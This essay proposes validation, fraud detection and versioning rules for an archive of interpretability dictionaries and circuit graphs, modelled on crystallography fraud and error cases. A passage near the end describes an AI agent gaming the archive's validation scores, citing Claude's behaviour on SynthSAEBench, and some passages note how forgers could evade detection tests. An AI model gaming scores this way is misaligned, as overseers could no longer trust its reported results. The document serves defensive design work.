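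For the original prompt, the depositor should write down a prediction that could turn out to be false. In the Dallas example, the prediction might be that suppressing the Texas features at a stated strength will at least halve the probability of "Austin". The archive would then check the output and any intermediate steps the depositor named, but skip links that are almost certain to be confirmed.

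Testing a graph on withheld prompts serves roughly the same purpose as calculating R-free for a protein structure. The archive could ask a language model to rewrite the Dallas prompt, keep the versions that Gemma still completes with "Austin", and apply the same test to 20 of them. If the prediction held on 17, the success rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 97%. That estimate is imprecise, but far more informative than one success on a prompt the author picked. Mueller and colleagues already do something similar for the sentences about names, with a private test set that uses people and objects that don't appear in the public one.

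Depositors could test their graph on their own paraphrases before submitting it. This would do no harm, since the goal is a graph that holds across many paraphrases. The archive should keep its own paraphrases hidden from depositors and use a new set for each deposit.

Paraphrases shift words to new positions, and some of the original features may not be active on them. The archive should therefore test groups of features, apply the change wherever they are active, and report how many were active each time. If the Texas features are active but suppressing them has no effect, that is evidence against the graph's explanation. If they are mostly inactive, the model may be using other Texas features or another route to the answer. The graph could still be right about its original prompt, but a broader claim would be unsupported.

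The random control shows how much any comparable intervention would change the output. Strong interventions can disrupt a model whichever features they target, so a fall in the probability of "Austin" means little if intervening on random features produces the same fall. The archive should use two kinds of random group, one with the same number of features as the group being tested and another that also matches its influence. These gave quite different results in Parekh's experiment, and the fairer comparison is with the group that has the larger effect.

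Software cannot yet judge the whole interpretation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five example passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, so an archive could check labels cheaply. Grouping features and deciding which paths matter are harder to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping in 2025 and found no method good enough for all their cases, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. The archive's tests can show whether a group of features has the predicted effect, but a referee would have to decide whether "Texas" is a fair name for the group.

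### One graph as one observation

Even with a good report, a circuit graph supports a narrower conclusion than a protein structure does. An atomic model has to fit thousands of measurements from a vast number of copies of the protein. Biologists can then use the structure to predict how the protein behaves outside the crystal, such as which drugs will bind to it. A circuit graph comes from one run of a language model on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare these graphs to "execution traces", which are step-by-step records of a single run of a program.

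Repeating the run gives practically the same graph, so only new prompts add evidence about how the model behaves in other cases. An archive could therefore have a separate type of entry for claims about a behaviour, such as "Gemma-2-2B identifies the state before it names the capital". The archive would choose a few dozen cities at random from a list, and the entry for this claim would link to their graphs and report how many contained the state step and passed the intervention test.

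## Finding fabricated and mistaken entries

Most of the checks described so far assume that deposited files are what the depositor says they are. In crystallography, a few people invented or reused their measurements, and others made honest mistakes that gave completely wrong structures fairly good scores. Other crystallographers later worked out what had happened, and many of their tests have equivalents for feature dictionaries and circuit graphs.

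### A protein in a vacuum

C3b is a protein that helps the immune system deal with bacteria and dying cells. In 2006 H. M. Krishna Murthy's group at the University of Alabama at Birmingham published a structure of it, PDB entry 2HR0, in *Nature*. Two other groups published C3b structures that year. The three structures agreed on ten of the protein's twelve domains, but in 2HR0 one of the remaining domains was unfolded and the other was in a different place.

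Four crystallographers examined the deposited files and published their doubts in 2007. Two were from a Utrecht group that had solved one of the competing structures. The others were Axel Brünger, who had introduced R-free, and Randy Read, who was later the first author of the PDB panel's recommendations on validation. They began by repeating the refinement calculations with two programs. The published statistics, the atomic model and the structure factors agreed with one another, so recalculating R-free would not have exposed a problem.

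The arrangement of the molecules was stranger, because they formed layers with an empty slab 30–40 Å thick between them, and a crystal needs contacts in every direction to hold together. The four searched the gap for a protein molecule that Murthy's group might have missed, but found no sign of one.

The data also lacked any trace of the disordered water, called bulk solvent, that fills the spaces between proteins in a crystal. This water reduces the contrast between a protein and its surroundings, which weakens the spots that carry the coarsest detail. A model without a correction for this effect should fit those spots very badly, with an R-factor above 0.5. 2HR0 fitted them exceptionally well without the correction, as if its proteins were in a vacuum.

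Finally, the four looked at the number that describes how blurred each atom is. Atoms on a protein's surface are usually more blurred because they can move more freely. In 2HR0 the blur hardly varied, even along stretches of chain that were almost completely exposed. The density for part of the unfolded domain was remarkably sharp, though nothing was holding it in place. The four called these features physically implausible but did not allege fraud. They said the question could be settled only with the original diffraction images.

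Murthy and three colleagues defended their structure. They argued that fragments of another protein, probably a contaminant, bridged the gap but were hard to see because their orientation varied across the crystal. They reported a second crystal form with no gap and nearly the same structure. They also said that the blur varied with exposure about as much as in a competing structure, after adjusting for that structure's much higher average blur. They added that other entries had similar R-free values and that corrections for solvent were contentious.

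A referee from another field might have found this convincing, but the evidence for the bridging fragments was weak. The program that placed them scored them at about 4 to 5, compared with 92 for C3b itself, and scores that low usually mean the program has found nothing. The reply did not offer the images.

In late 2009 the university announced that a number of structures from Murthy's laboratory, including 2HR0, would have to be removed from the PDB. *Black sheep among the flock of protein structures*, an editorial on the announcement, lists 13 PDB identifiers. It reports that the structures appeared to be deliberate fabrications and that there was no evidence that anyone had collected experimental data for them. Half had no structure factors on file, which broke the rules of the journals and funders and would have made it impossible to run the test that exposed 2HR0.

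### A birch pollen allergen

Rupp (2012), in *Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model*, describes finding PDB entry 3k78 by accident during a routine search of PDB_REDO, a database of automatically re-refined structures. The entry's R-free and R were unremarkable for a resolution of 2.8 Å, but re-refinement had lowered both much further than it should have. Both values kept falling when Rupp refined the model again.

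| Stage | R-free | R |
|---|---:|---:|
| As deposited | 0.298 | 0.274 |
| Automatic re-refinement by PDB_REDO | 0.177 | 0.126 |
| Rupp, conventional settings | 0.131 | 0.068 |
| Rupp, after turning off the solvent correction and loosening the restraints | 0.040 | 0.019 |

By the third stage, the values were typical of structures at atomic resolution. Eleven misplaced amino acids had moved almost exactly to their positions in 1fm4, the depositors' starting model, which is an older structure of a nearly identical allergen. The data again showed no sign of solvent. Rupp concluded that someone had calculated the structure factors from a model, which is why a model could fit them almost perfectly. As a control, Rupp refined 1fm4 in the same way, and it hardly changed.

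The noise in 3k78 was also wrong. Each measurement comes with an estimate of its error. Imperfections in the equipment limit the ratio of signal to error, which rarely exceeds 30 even for the strongest spots. The ratio falls towards the finest detail, where it commonly averages about 2, but in 3k78 it still averaged above 20. Rupp could closely imitate the entry's error estimates in a spreadsheet by combining each spot's intensity with a random number.

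The most telling clue was a set of missing atoms. In 1fm4, the depositors had marked some atoms at the ends of nine side chains as absent, a common practice when the map is too faint to show them. In 3k78, the same nine amino acids had absent atoms, but the marks were shifted by two places in the list of atoms, which left some side chains with a gap in the middle and a detached tip. A map made from real measurements would have shown density where the model lacked atoms. The map for 3k78 was empty in those places, so the reported measurements must have come from a model with the same shift.

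Zaborsky, Brunner and colleagues, who co-wrote the immunology paper that included the structure, replied in *Response to Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model* (2012). They stated that their co-author Robert Schwarzenbacher had been solely responsible for the crystallography, had admitted fabricating the data and had apologised. According to a note added before publication, he then withdrew the admission. The University of Salzburg had by then asked Austria's research-integrity agency to investigate.

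Rupp also reports a scan of about 40,000 entries for abnormal solvent. Both 3k78 and 2HR0 stood out clearly, as did two entries whose depositors had uploaded calculated structure factors by mistake. The scan can detect calculated data but can't show why somebody deposited them. A simple swap of calculated for measured data couldn't explain 3k78, because the deposited model would then have fitted the deposited data almost perfectly from the start. Rupp points out that anyone who deposits the wrong data by mistake should be able to correct the error easily by supplying the real measurements.

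### Eighteen compounds from one data set

The forgers in the largest fraud of this period used real measurements. In *Editorial*, Harrison, Simpson and Weil (2009) announced that authors had falsified at least 70 small-molecule structures in *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, mainly in 2007. The forgers took the data from a correctly solved structure, changed one or more atoms in the model, and published the result as a new compound. For example, they could turn a copper complex into a zinc, nickel or iron complex. They produced 18 "new" structures from one data set.

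These substitutions made the fit worse, but not enough to cause concern. Some hardly affected it, because the electron densities of neighbouring lanthanide metals differ very little, as Clegg (2021) notes in *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts*. The forgers also altered the dimensions of the crystal's repeating unit by up to 4% and deleted some measurements, which made the reuse harder to spot.

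Ton Spek discovered the fraud while testing the journal's checking software on back issues. The software flagged odd distances between metal atoms and their neighbours, and bonded atoms whose vibrations didn't match. These warnings led to the discovery that several structures shared the same data. The investigators then used a program by Toine Schreurs that compares two files of structure factors, and examined other papers by the same authors. One group agreed to retract 41 papers and another agreed to retract 29.

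The journal's editors had already rejected many other doubtful submissions, but had reasonably assumed that each was an isolated case of incompetence or an honest mistake. According to Harrison and colleagues, editors across the *Acta* journals had thought it almost inconceivable that anyone would submit a fake crystal structure.

Chemistry alone could have shown that many of the structures were wrong. *Validation of experimental molecular crystal structures with dispersion-corrected density functional theory calculations* describes a test of 20 fake organic structures in which a program adjusted the positions of the atoms to lower the energy. The atoms moved by about 0.5 Å, far enough to show that the published structures were incorrect. But the people who published them could have replied that they had only misplaced some hydrogen atoms. That excuse could not explain why two different compounds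 had identical measurements.

### Honest mistakes with good scores

Geoffrey Chang's laboratory retracted its five wrong structures of the transport proteins MsbA and EmrE because of a sign error. To obtain phases, the group had soaked heavy atoms into its crystals. These atoms make one spot in a pair slightly brighter than the other, and which spot is brighter helps distinguish the correct density map from its mirror image. A program written in the laboratory swapped the two spots.

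Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, repeated the mistake on purpose with data from two other proteins. Standard programs gave essentially the same quality statistics either way. For the protein with data at 1.8 Å, one measure was 73.5% with the correct sign and 73.6% with the wrong one. The two maps were equally clear, but one was the mirror image of the other. At 1.8 Å a crystallographer would probably notice, because a normal protein chain doesn't fit a mirror-image map. At 4.5 Å, the resolution of the first MsbA structure, it is very hard to see which way the helices turn.

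Chang's group fitted a normal chain into the mirror-image map, so essentially every atom was in the wrong place. The first model's R-free was 45%, at the top of the range for structures of similar resolution, which should have been a warning. The group attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal and refined 16 copies of the model together, which lowered R-free to 38%. For three of the five structures, the group also left out the weakest measurements.

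The withheld spots were not fully independent either. The crystals contained several near-identical copies of the protein, which made some spots related to others. The group chose the withheld spots at random, so many of them were related to spots that the program had used for fitting. One of the wrong MsbA structures had an R-free of 33%, whereas the corrected version has 36%.

Some biologists had doubts early on. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, said his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why" (Gawrylewski, *Retractions unsettle structural bio*). *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* (Korkhov and Tate, 2009) reports that the EmrE structures were also completely different from an earlier structure determined by electron microscopy. The decisive evidence on MsbA came in 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published the structure of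 a related transporter. By then other papers had cited the five retracted ones 729 times.

Sign errors still occur, though usually with milder consequences. Li, Muñoz Pérez and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of helical symmetry parameters in the EMDB*, compared the recorded twist of 2,025 helical structures in the electron microscopy archive with the deposited maps. They found that the twist had the wrong sign in 151 entries (7.5%), and that in another ten the depositor had apparently swapped two of the recorded values. Software did most of the checking, and people reviewed the cases it couldn't resolve.

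In another case, the crystals contained the wrong protein. A group published three structures of human SMN, a protein whose loss causes a severe muscle-wasting disease. Weiss, Diederichs and colleagues (2016), in *A critical examination of the recently reported crystal structures*, presented evidence that two of the data sets came from Hfq and Gab, bacterial proteins that often contaminate human proteins produced in bacteria. Nobody could examine the third structure, because the group had deposited neither its coordinates nor its diffraction data.

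Helliwell and colleagues describe how the protein was identified as Hfq. In the published models, water-repelling side chains pointed outwards instead of into the core, which is a bad sign in any protein. The crystal's repeating unit resembled that of known Hfq crystals, and an Hfq model gave a 10% better R-free. They also mention researchers who realised that they had crystallised a contaminant themselves, and who identified it by having a program try representative shapes from across the known protein structures.

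### Who noticed, and how

| Case | Who noticed | What they used | Why routine checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2HR0 | Authors of a competing structure, with two experts on methods | Coordinates and structure factors | The data and the model agreed |
| 3k78 | A crystallographer searching a database of re-refined structures | Structure factors | The deposited scores looked ordinary |
| *Acta E* | A developer testing software on old papers | Structure factors from many papers | Editors had looked at each paper separately |
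| MsbA and EmrE | Researchers working on the same or related proteins | Other structures of those proteins | The statistics are the same with the wrong sign, and R-free was within the usual range |
| SMN | Crystallographers and biologists at seven institutions | Structure factors for two of the three structures | The usual scores don't test whether the crystal contains the right protein |

Peer reviewers missed the problems in all of these structures, and journals published them. In four of the five cases, other researchers could find the problems because the measurements had been deposited. In the fifth, the measurements were missing, and the first wrong structure remained accepted until another laboratory did a new experiment.

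Luck also played a large part. Spek and Rupp both found their first suspicious entries while doing something else. Experts investigated 2HR0 and SMN, and Read was among them both times. An archive can't count on experts having the time to look, but it can run the kinds of scan that worked, particularly those that compare entries with one another.

These cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because they include only fabrications that were caught. Whoever produced the data for 3k78 left out the solvent and made the errors far too small. A more careful forger could simulate the solvent and realistic errors, and would know to do so now that the tests are public. The number of fabricated structures still in the PDB is therefore unknown, though the scan of 40,000 entries suggests that crude ones are rare.

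### False dictionaries and graphs

No fabricated feature dictionary or circuit graph seems to have been reported. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people recompute anyone else's results, and the editors of *Acta E* had no record of fabrication until Spek ran his tests. Honest mistakes are probably much more common, and an archive could look for mistakes and fabrication with the same tests.

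| What is false | How to expose it |
|---|---|
| Weights copied from another dictionary | Compare its features with those of every dictionary for the same or a related model |
| Invented scores | Recalculate them |
| Invented edges or interventions in a graph | Regenerate the graph and repeat the interventions |
| Selected examples | Use passages and prompts chosen after the deposit |
| Evaluation text used in training | Compare scores on the published text and on new text |
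| Wrong layer or model | Try the dictionary at every layer and on related models |
| Wrong sign | Change features in the running model and see which way the output moves |
| Invented activations from a closed model | Look for reconstruction that is too accurate |

**Copied weights.** Someone could download a dictionary, shuffle its features, add a little noise and deposit it as new. A hash of the file would be completely different, but a direct comparison of the features would expose the copy, much as Schreurs's program did for crystal data. Paulo and Belrose's separately trained dictionaries shared fewer than half their features, but in a copy nearly every feature would have a partner with a cosine similarity close to 1. Adding random noise a tenth as long as each feature would lower the similarity only to

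1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

Adding noise half as long as a feature's vector would noticeably damage the dictionary, but the altered feature would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.89 to the original. Comparing two dictionaries of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B takes roughly 1.2 trillion arithmetic operations, which a data-centre processor can do in well under a second.

The archive should include related models in the comparison. Otherwise someone could relabel a base model's dictionary as one for the instruction-tuned version, which is equivalent to changing copper to zinc in a crystal structure. A close match can also be legitimate, since people do start training from existing dictionaries, but they should have to say so in the entry.

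The archive can check for invented scores by recalculating them, allowing for chance variation. If a depositor reported 0.80 for sparse probing and the archive got 0.72, the gap would be more than twice the smallest reliable difference in Chanin's audit. That gap would need an explanation, though a different version of the test would be more likely than fraud. The archive can check a graph the same way, because anyone with the model, the transcoders and the prompt can regenerate it.

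A depositor can mislead people with real results by publishing only the favorable ones. If an intervention has a 2% chance of appearing to work on any given prompt, a researcher who tries 200 prompts can expect about four successes to publish. A feature's page can also mislead by showing only passages that fit the label. Rerunning the published examples would confirm them all, so the archive has to choose new ones. For a feature, these should include passages where it is weakly active as well as those where it is most active.

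Accidentally including evaluation text in a dictionary's training data should make little difference if the dictionary sees it only once. The text that SAEBench uses to measure loss recovered has about 410,000 tokens, or 0.04% of a training run of a billion tokens. Someone who trained on it repeatedly could gain much more, but the archive could detect this by testing the dictionary on new text of the same kind, where it would do worse. The archive should remove near-duplicates of the evaluation text from the new text, because web pages copy one another. Otherwise the test would have the same weakness as Chang's randomly chosen spots.

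**Wrong layer or model.** A mislabelled dictionary is like the SMN crystals, and the archive can identify it in a similar way to trying many known protein shapes. It can run the model once, record the activations at every layer, and find the layer whose activations the dictionary reconstructs best. If the entry says layer 13 and the best match is clearly layer 12, somebody probably started counting layers from the wrong number. The archive could then repeat the test on other versions of the model. Neighbouring layers can be similar enough to make the answer uncertain, so if the result is close, the archive should only ask the depositor about it.

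Chang's sign error has an exact counterpart in dictionaries. Suppose a program reverses the sign of every activation before saving it, so that x becomes −x. If W_enc, W_dec and b_dec also change sign, the SAE's output becomes −x̂ and the error ‖x − x̂‖² is unchanged, so training on the reversed activations would work just as well. The features would be active on the same passages and get the same labels, so every score the depositor calculated from the saved activations would look normal. The fault would appear as soon as someone put the reconstruction back into the real model.

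The software for circuit graphs ignores minus signs when it calculates influence, so a graph with every sign flipped would get the same completeness and replacement scores. It would show "Texas" suppressing "Austin" when "Texas" actually promotes "Austin". An intervention reveals the mistake only if the depositor has predicted the direction of the effect. Li and colleagues found a 7.5% error rate for a different kind of number in a different archive, but their result suggests that a routine check of signs would be worth the small effort.

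### Results that are too good

The strongest sign of a problem in PDB entry 3k78 was an R-free value that no real experiment at 2.8 Å could produce. Interpretability methods also have typical limits, and a result well beyond them is worth rechecking.

This matters most for closed models, because outsiders have to rely on activations supplied by the company. Someone could fake a sample of activations by choosing some features and adding up their directions, much as the data in 3k78 were calculated from the structural model. The dictionary would then reconstruct the sample almost perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE explained about 85% of the variance at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, so a dictionary that explained 99.9% with 60 active features would be hard to believe. As with the two entries Rupp found, the cause could be a mistake, such as uploading the reconstructions instead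 of the activations.

A forger could hide this by adding noise, but realistic noise is hard to invent. Reconstruction errors in real models depend on the text, as with the oddly spelled words in Ameisen and colleagues' malware example, and uniform noise would lack such patterns. The archive could deliberately include text for which the dictionary has few suitable features, such as text in a rare language. If the dictionary reconstructed that text as well as ordinary English, the data would have the same gaps as the dictionary, like the missing atoms in 3k78.

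Agreement between training runs can also be suspiciously high. An archive that asks for a second run gives depositors a reason to fake one by adding noise to the first, and a depositor could also reuse the random seed by mistake. If a depositor reported 99% agreement for a dictionary like those Paulo and Belrose tested, the two runs probably weren't separate, but the expected agreement varies a lot with a dictionary's size and design.

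Crystallographers can judge what is too good to be true more confidently than interpretability researchers can, because they know how detectors behave and that protein crystals contain water. Nobody knows how accurately a sparse dictionary could reconstruct a model's activations, so a real advance would look suspicious at first. When a result looks too good, the archive should therefore ask for evidence that an honest depositor would already have, such as training logs and copies of the dictionary saved partway through training. Critics of 2HR0 asked for diffraction images for much the same reason. A determined forger could still fake this evidence, but faking a consistent set of files takes much more work than faking one.

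### What open weights make possible

Nobody could rerun Murthy's experiment. Other crystallographers could have tried to grow new crystals of C3b, but these might have had a different form, and Murthy could have said they captured the protein in a different state. More than two years passed between the published challenge and the university's announcement.

With an open model, an outsider can regenerate the activations from the same weights and text, so inventing them would be pointless and the archive doesn't need subtle tests for fabricated data. To check loss recovered for a dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, the archive would have to run the model three times over SAEBench's 410,000 tokens. This would take about a minute on one A100, by the arithmetic used earlier for a billion tokens. The archive could recompute the activations, scores, graph edges and intervention effects for every deposit,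 whereas crystallographers have never been able to do anything comparable.

Rerunning an experiment can't show how many prompts a researcher tried, or what proprietary text went into training. If everyone uses the same library, rerunning also repeats any mistake in it. Chang's group obtained consistent results for five years partly because it kept using the same faulty program. The archive should also rerun important results with separate software written by other people.

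Outsiders have a harder time checking results from closed models than crystallographers have checking protein structures. Chang's mistake was discovered because other laboratories could study the same proteins and their relatives. No other laboratory can make its own copy of Claude, so outsiders can't run an independent experiment unless Anthropic allows it. They can check whether the numbers in a deposited graph add up, but consistency is weak evidence, as 2HR0 showed. Of the tests described here, only an auditor's rerun on Anthropic's computers would reliably catch activations invented by a careful forger.

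### Deposits made in bulk

The *Acta E* forgers needed little effort for each additional structure, and later forgers seem to have worked on a larger scale. *The four Rs and crystal structure analysis* (Helliwell and Massera, 2022) mentions a preliminary report on a paper mill that had allegedly produced nearly 800 papers on invented metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystalline materials. Many of the papers had accompanying structures in the main small-molecule database, and its staff were investigating.

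There seems to be no documented case of AI agents flooding an interpretability archive with dictionaries tuned to its scores. But an agent could already treat an archive's validation report as Claude treated SynthSAEBench in Chanin's experiment, and keep adjusting its dictionaries until the scores rose. This could happen without the agent or its owner intending to deceive anyone. If it is possible to raise the score without making a better dictionary, the agent is likely to find a way to do so.

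A depositor can also get a high score just by submitting many entries. If an agent deposits 100 equally good variants of a dictionary and advertises the one that scores highest on a noisy test, that score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. The archive could correct this by retesting any highly ranked entry with new text and a new random seed, and publishing only the second result. It should also show how many dictionaries each depositor has submitted for the same place in the same model.

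Comparisons between entries would help most, because a single deposit from a large batch may look normal on its own. The archive could test each new deposit for copied weights and group near-identical dictionaries under one entry, so that they don't fill the comparison group and distort other entries' percentile ranks. When it finds one false deposit, it should examine everything else from the same source. The investigators of *Acta E* started with a few odd bond lengths and found 70 papers this way.

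## Correcting, withdrawing and maintaining entries

In December 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham asked the PDB to withdraw 12 of Murthy's entries. The PDB withdrew one of them that month, but seven were still in the current release in the spring of 2018. The PDB kept them as a matter of policy. It archives structures and does not judge misconduct, so it normally waits for an author, a journal or a government body to settle the matter.

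### When the PDB withdraws an entry

Most withdrawals are routine, with depositors replacing an old model with a better one. The wwPDB (2025) also lists three situations in which it withdraws an entry without a replacement. A depositor can withdraw an unpublished structure that turns out to be wrong. If a journal retracts a paper, the PDB withdraws the structure when the journal asks or the reasons for the retraction undermine the structure. A third party, such as the depositor's employer, can also request a withdrawal, but the PDB agrees only if the journal has retracted the paper or a government body has published a formal finding.

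Murthy's university was a third party, so its investigation was not enough. The formal finding eventually came from the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service. The withdrawal dates below come from the wwPDB.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | The PDB releases 2HR0 |
| 2007 | Four crystallographers publish their doubts about it |
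| December 2009 | The university asks for the withdrawal of 12 entries; the PDB withdraws 1BEF after a journal retraction |
| February 2010 | The PDB withdraws three more after retractions |
| January 2016 | The PDB withdraws 2HR0 |
| January 2018 | A judge upholds the ORI's findings |
| 13 April 2018 | The PDB receives the ORI's request |
| 9 May 2018 | The PDB withdraws the last seven |

The PDB acted on the request from the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) in less than four weeks, so the journals and the official inquiry caused nearly all the delay. The ORI (2018) lists nine papers with false results. Journals had retracted four of them by then, and *PNAS* had published a notice of concern about two more.

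*Nature* was the slowest of the journals that did retract. The website Retraction Watch reports that three of the C3b paper's authors supported the retraction, two (including Murthy) opposed it and one did not respond. One of the three told the site that *Nature* had asked for objections only about two months earlier.

### Due process and continued use

Murthy contested the ORI's findings before an administrative law judge. According to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Amended Recommended Decision* (2018), Murthy admitted the structures contained serious errors but called them honest mistakes of a kind everyone makes. Murthy also argued that the ORI had to show how the fraud was carried out and compare the disputed entries with the other 132,000 or so in the archive. The judge disagreed because the same physically impossible features had recurred over nearly a decade.

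An archive has good reasons to wait for a decision like this. Two anonymous referees who looked at 2HR0 early in the investigation thought it was too early to conclude that the cause was fraud rather than incompetence. Two of the four critics also came from a laboratory that had solved a competing structure. These critics were right, but an archive that withdrew entries whenever a competitor complained would sometimes punish honest people.

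Waiting also did harm. Other researchers cited the false papers at least 622 times. A faster decision would have prevented only some of those citations, because others were made before anyone had raised doubts. But anyone who downloaded one of the last seven structures between 2010 and 2018 was using a model that the depositor's university had disowned.

The PDB could have reduced this harm without judging Murthy. *PNAS* published its notice of concern in April 2010, four months after the university's announcement. A notice on each PDB entry saying that the university had asked for the entry to be withdrawn would have been true whatever the judge later decided. When a paper appears before the depositor has resolved a problem that curators found, the PDB already releases the structure with a "caveat" in its file. Extending caveats to serious challenges raised after release would be a small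 change.

The Murthy case also shows that a correction can hide a problem. When critics pointed out impossible gaps in entries 1G40 and 1L6K, Murthy blamed uploading errors and sent replacements. The new data for 1G40 removed the gap but put several atoms in the same place. The replacement for 1L6K, 2OU1, was almost the same model with some atoms shifted. An archive therefore has to check replacements as strictly as new deposits and keep the old files so people can compare the versions.

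### Old files and new versions

The PDB removes obsolete entries from its current release, but anyone can still download their files. The page for 2HR0, which Abdul Ajees, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2006) deposited as *Structure of Complement C3b*, still shows the title, the authors, the date of withdrawal and the reason, "paper retraction". In a notice from about 2011, *A few words on obsoleted entries and validation reports*, Zardecki explained that the archive had historically not recorded why it withdrew entries without replacing them. Under a new policy, the retraction notice became the entry's citation.

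The main obstacle to honest corrections used to be that any change to the coordinates required a new PDB identifier, which left published papers pointing to the old model. PDBj's *PDB Entry Versioning* (2019) describes the system introduced in October 2017, which lets depositors update the coordinates and keep the identifier. A new entry is version 1-0. Correcting an author's name would make it 1-1, and replacing the coordinates would then make it 2-0. The PDB keeps every major version, but only the latest minor version of each.

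Depositors cannot change the experimental data in this way. New data require a new entry with a new identifier, so each identifier always refers to the same experiment. To protect curators' time, the wwPDB also limited depositors to one replacement per entry and three per principal investigator each year, as its *Improve Your Previously-Released Coordinates AND Keep Your Original PDB ID* explains.

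Only the depositors and the wwPDB can update an entry, and depositors do so fairly rarely. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives several reasons. Scientists tend to see a structure as their personal contribution, and the person who did the work has often moved to another job. If someone else deposits a better version, the original group may take it as criticism. Crystallographers also get used to leaving errors in place, because errors are easy to find but take a lot of effort to correct.

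Outsiders can deposit their own interpretation of someone else's data if they have a peer-reviewed paper about it, and their model gets a separate identifier. *Avoiding pitfalls when modelling ligands in macromolecular crystallography* (2026) points out that the American centre's website links the original entry to the reinterpretation, but the original's downloadable file has no such link, so a program that reads only the file will miss the correction.

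The same paper describes entry 3d0b, the structure of a protein bound to a drug-like molecule. The deposited measurements evidently came from a crystal with a different molecule, probably because someone uploaded the wrong file. Other crystallographers reported this in 2009, and the entry still had the wrong data 17 years later.

### Improving old models automatically

PDB_REDO, the database in which Rupp came across the fabricated allergen, doesn't need the depositors' cooperation because it publishes improved models separately, without changing the PDB's entries. Its software first recalculates the R-factor from the deposited files, and stops if the result differs from the depositor's by more than ten percentage points. It then refines the model with a range of settings, removes unsupported water molecules and, if the map is clear enough, turns misplaced sections of the backbone and rebuilds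 side chains. After a final refinement, it picks the version that best fits the withheld measurements, rejecting any that show signs of overfitting.

In the first large test, in 2009, Joosten and colleagues refined 15,034 models without rebuilding them and improved the R-free of 10,046 (67%). In 2012, after adding the rebuilding steps, they tested 12,000 entries and lowered R-free by 1.8 percentage points on average. At least three quality measures improved in 85% of the models, and every measure got worse in only 0.5%. Some of the gain in R-free may come from selection, since the software uses R-free to choose between versions. The backbone angles also improved, which Joosten and colleagues consider more independent evidence.

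Results were less consistent when crystallographers submitted their own models, many of them unfinished. Joosten, Long and colleagues analysed 1,167 of these submissions in *The PDB_REDO server for macromolecular structure model optimization* (2014). R-free improved significantly in 40% and got significantly worse in 9%, though the original value was misleadingly low in some of that 9%.

Automatic refinement can't fix every structure. It does not refit ligands, and it needs structure factors, which many old entries lack. *A Critical Look at the Crystal Structures of cAMP-Dependent Protein Kinases* describes entry 3pvb, whose depositors reported an R-free of 0.290. Recalculation gave 0.340, and PDB_REDO lowered it only to 0.326 and left the geometry as poor as before.

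Read and colleagues considered re-refinement outside the PDB's task, and leaving it to a separate project seems right. The PDB preserves what the depositors concluded, so readers can check a paper against the model its authors used, while PDB_REDO offers a model that is usually better. The PDB benefits too, because the 2012 tests uncovered more than 800 fixable errors in its files, mostly in the annotation.

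Retraining a feature dictionary would produce a partly different set of features, so the dictionary can't be improved in quite this way. Its labels can be, because a language model wrote them and newer models may write better ones. If each of Neuronpedia's 50 million searchable items required 2,000 tokens of evidence and instructions, relabelling them all would take 100 billion input tokens. At an assumed $0.10 per million tokens, that would cost $10,000, plus the cost of the output. A separate project could do this every year or two and leave the depositors' labels in place.

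### Who sets the rules and who pays

The wwPDB is a partnership governed by a written charter. Its members are the data centres in the United States, Britain and Japan and the specialist archives for nuclear magnetic resonance and electron microscopy. A Chinese centre is an associate member. The members' leaders decide on exceptions to the rules and meet an outside advisory committee every year. Task forces of experts recommend checks for each experimental method, and the wwPDB's staff implement them.

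Most of the money comes from governments and charities. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy fund the American centre. In 2023 the centre budgeted about $7.5 million for three tasks: $2.8 million for processing 6,698 deposits (roughly $420 each), $2.2 million for preserving the archive (about $10 per entry) and $2.5 million for distributing the data. Repeating the experiments behind the archive would cost an estimated $21 billion.

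Electron microscopy shows how this system handles a new method. When its task force first met in 2010, the archives held only about 1,000 maps and 250 atomic models from microscopy, mostly at low resolution. According to Kleywegt and colleagues, the group made some preliminary recommendations and identified many questions that needed research. It advised microscopists to keep the data for the two half-maps separate from the start. Better detectors then produced many more detailed structures. By June 2026 there were 58,906 maps and 35,221 models, according to EMDataResource's *Keep your ID*.

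The PDB did not require depositors to submit the two half-maps until February 2022, and the first rank for the fit between model and map was introduced in 2025, 15 years after that first meeting. Some of this caution was justified. An early measure of fit counted the atoms inside the map's surface, but depositors chose the density level at which the software drew that surface. They could lower the level to enlarge the surface and improve the score without changing the model.

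The experts who met in 2020 recommended testing new measures before adding them to the official validation report. The microscopy archive first shows each measure on separate web pages, where specialists can see how it performs on structures they know and across the whole archive. Only measures that prove reliable and are widely accepted move into the report. The wwPDB also planned a standing group for 2024 that would work by email and regular online meetings, to give advice faster than occasional workshops could.

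### Withdrawing and updating dictionaries

The PDB's grounds for withdrawal would cover few disputes in interpretability. No journal can retract a company's blog post, and the ORI has no authority over research without public-health funding. But an archive for open models can rerun the results itself. If a dictionary does not reproduce its deposited activations, the archive can say so without deciding whether the depositor was careless or dishonest. It could add a notice immediately, allow perhaps 60 days for a corrected file, and then make the entry obsolete. With a closed model, it could only publish the dispute until an auditor had repeated the work.

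Dictionaries and labels need separate version numbers because people correct them at different times. A simple scheme would be:

| Change | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Retraining, or a different revision of the AI model | New entry with a new identifier |
| Corrected weights, thresholds or scaling | New major version of the dictionary |
| Corrected description | New minor version of the dictionary |
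| New or edited labels | New version of the label set only |

A retrained dictionary needs a new identifier because feature 29,660 might mean "Texas" in one training run and something unrelated in the next. Correcting a label doesn't change the features or the arithmetic of any circuit graph, but it can change what readers conclude from the graph. Each graph's record should therefore list the versions of both the dictionary and the labels it used.

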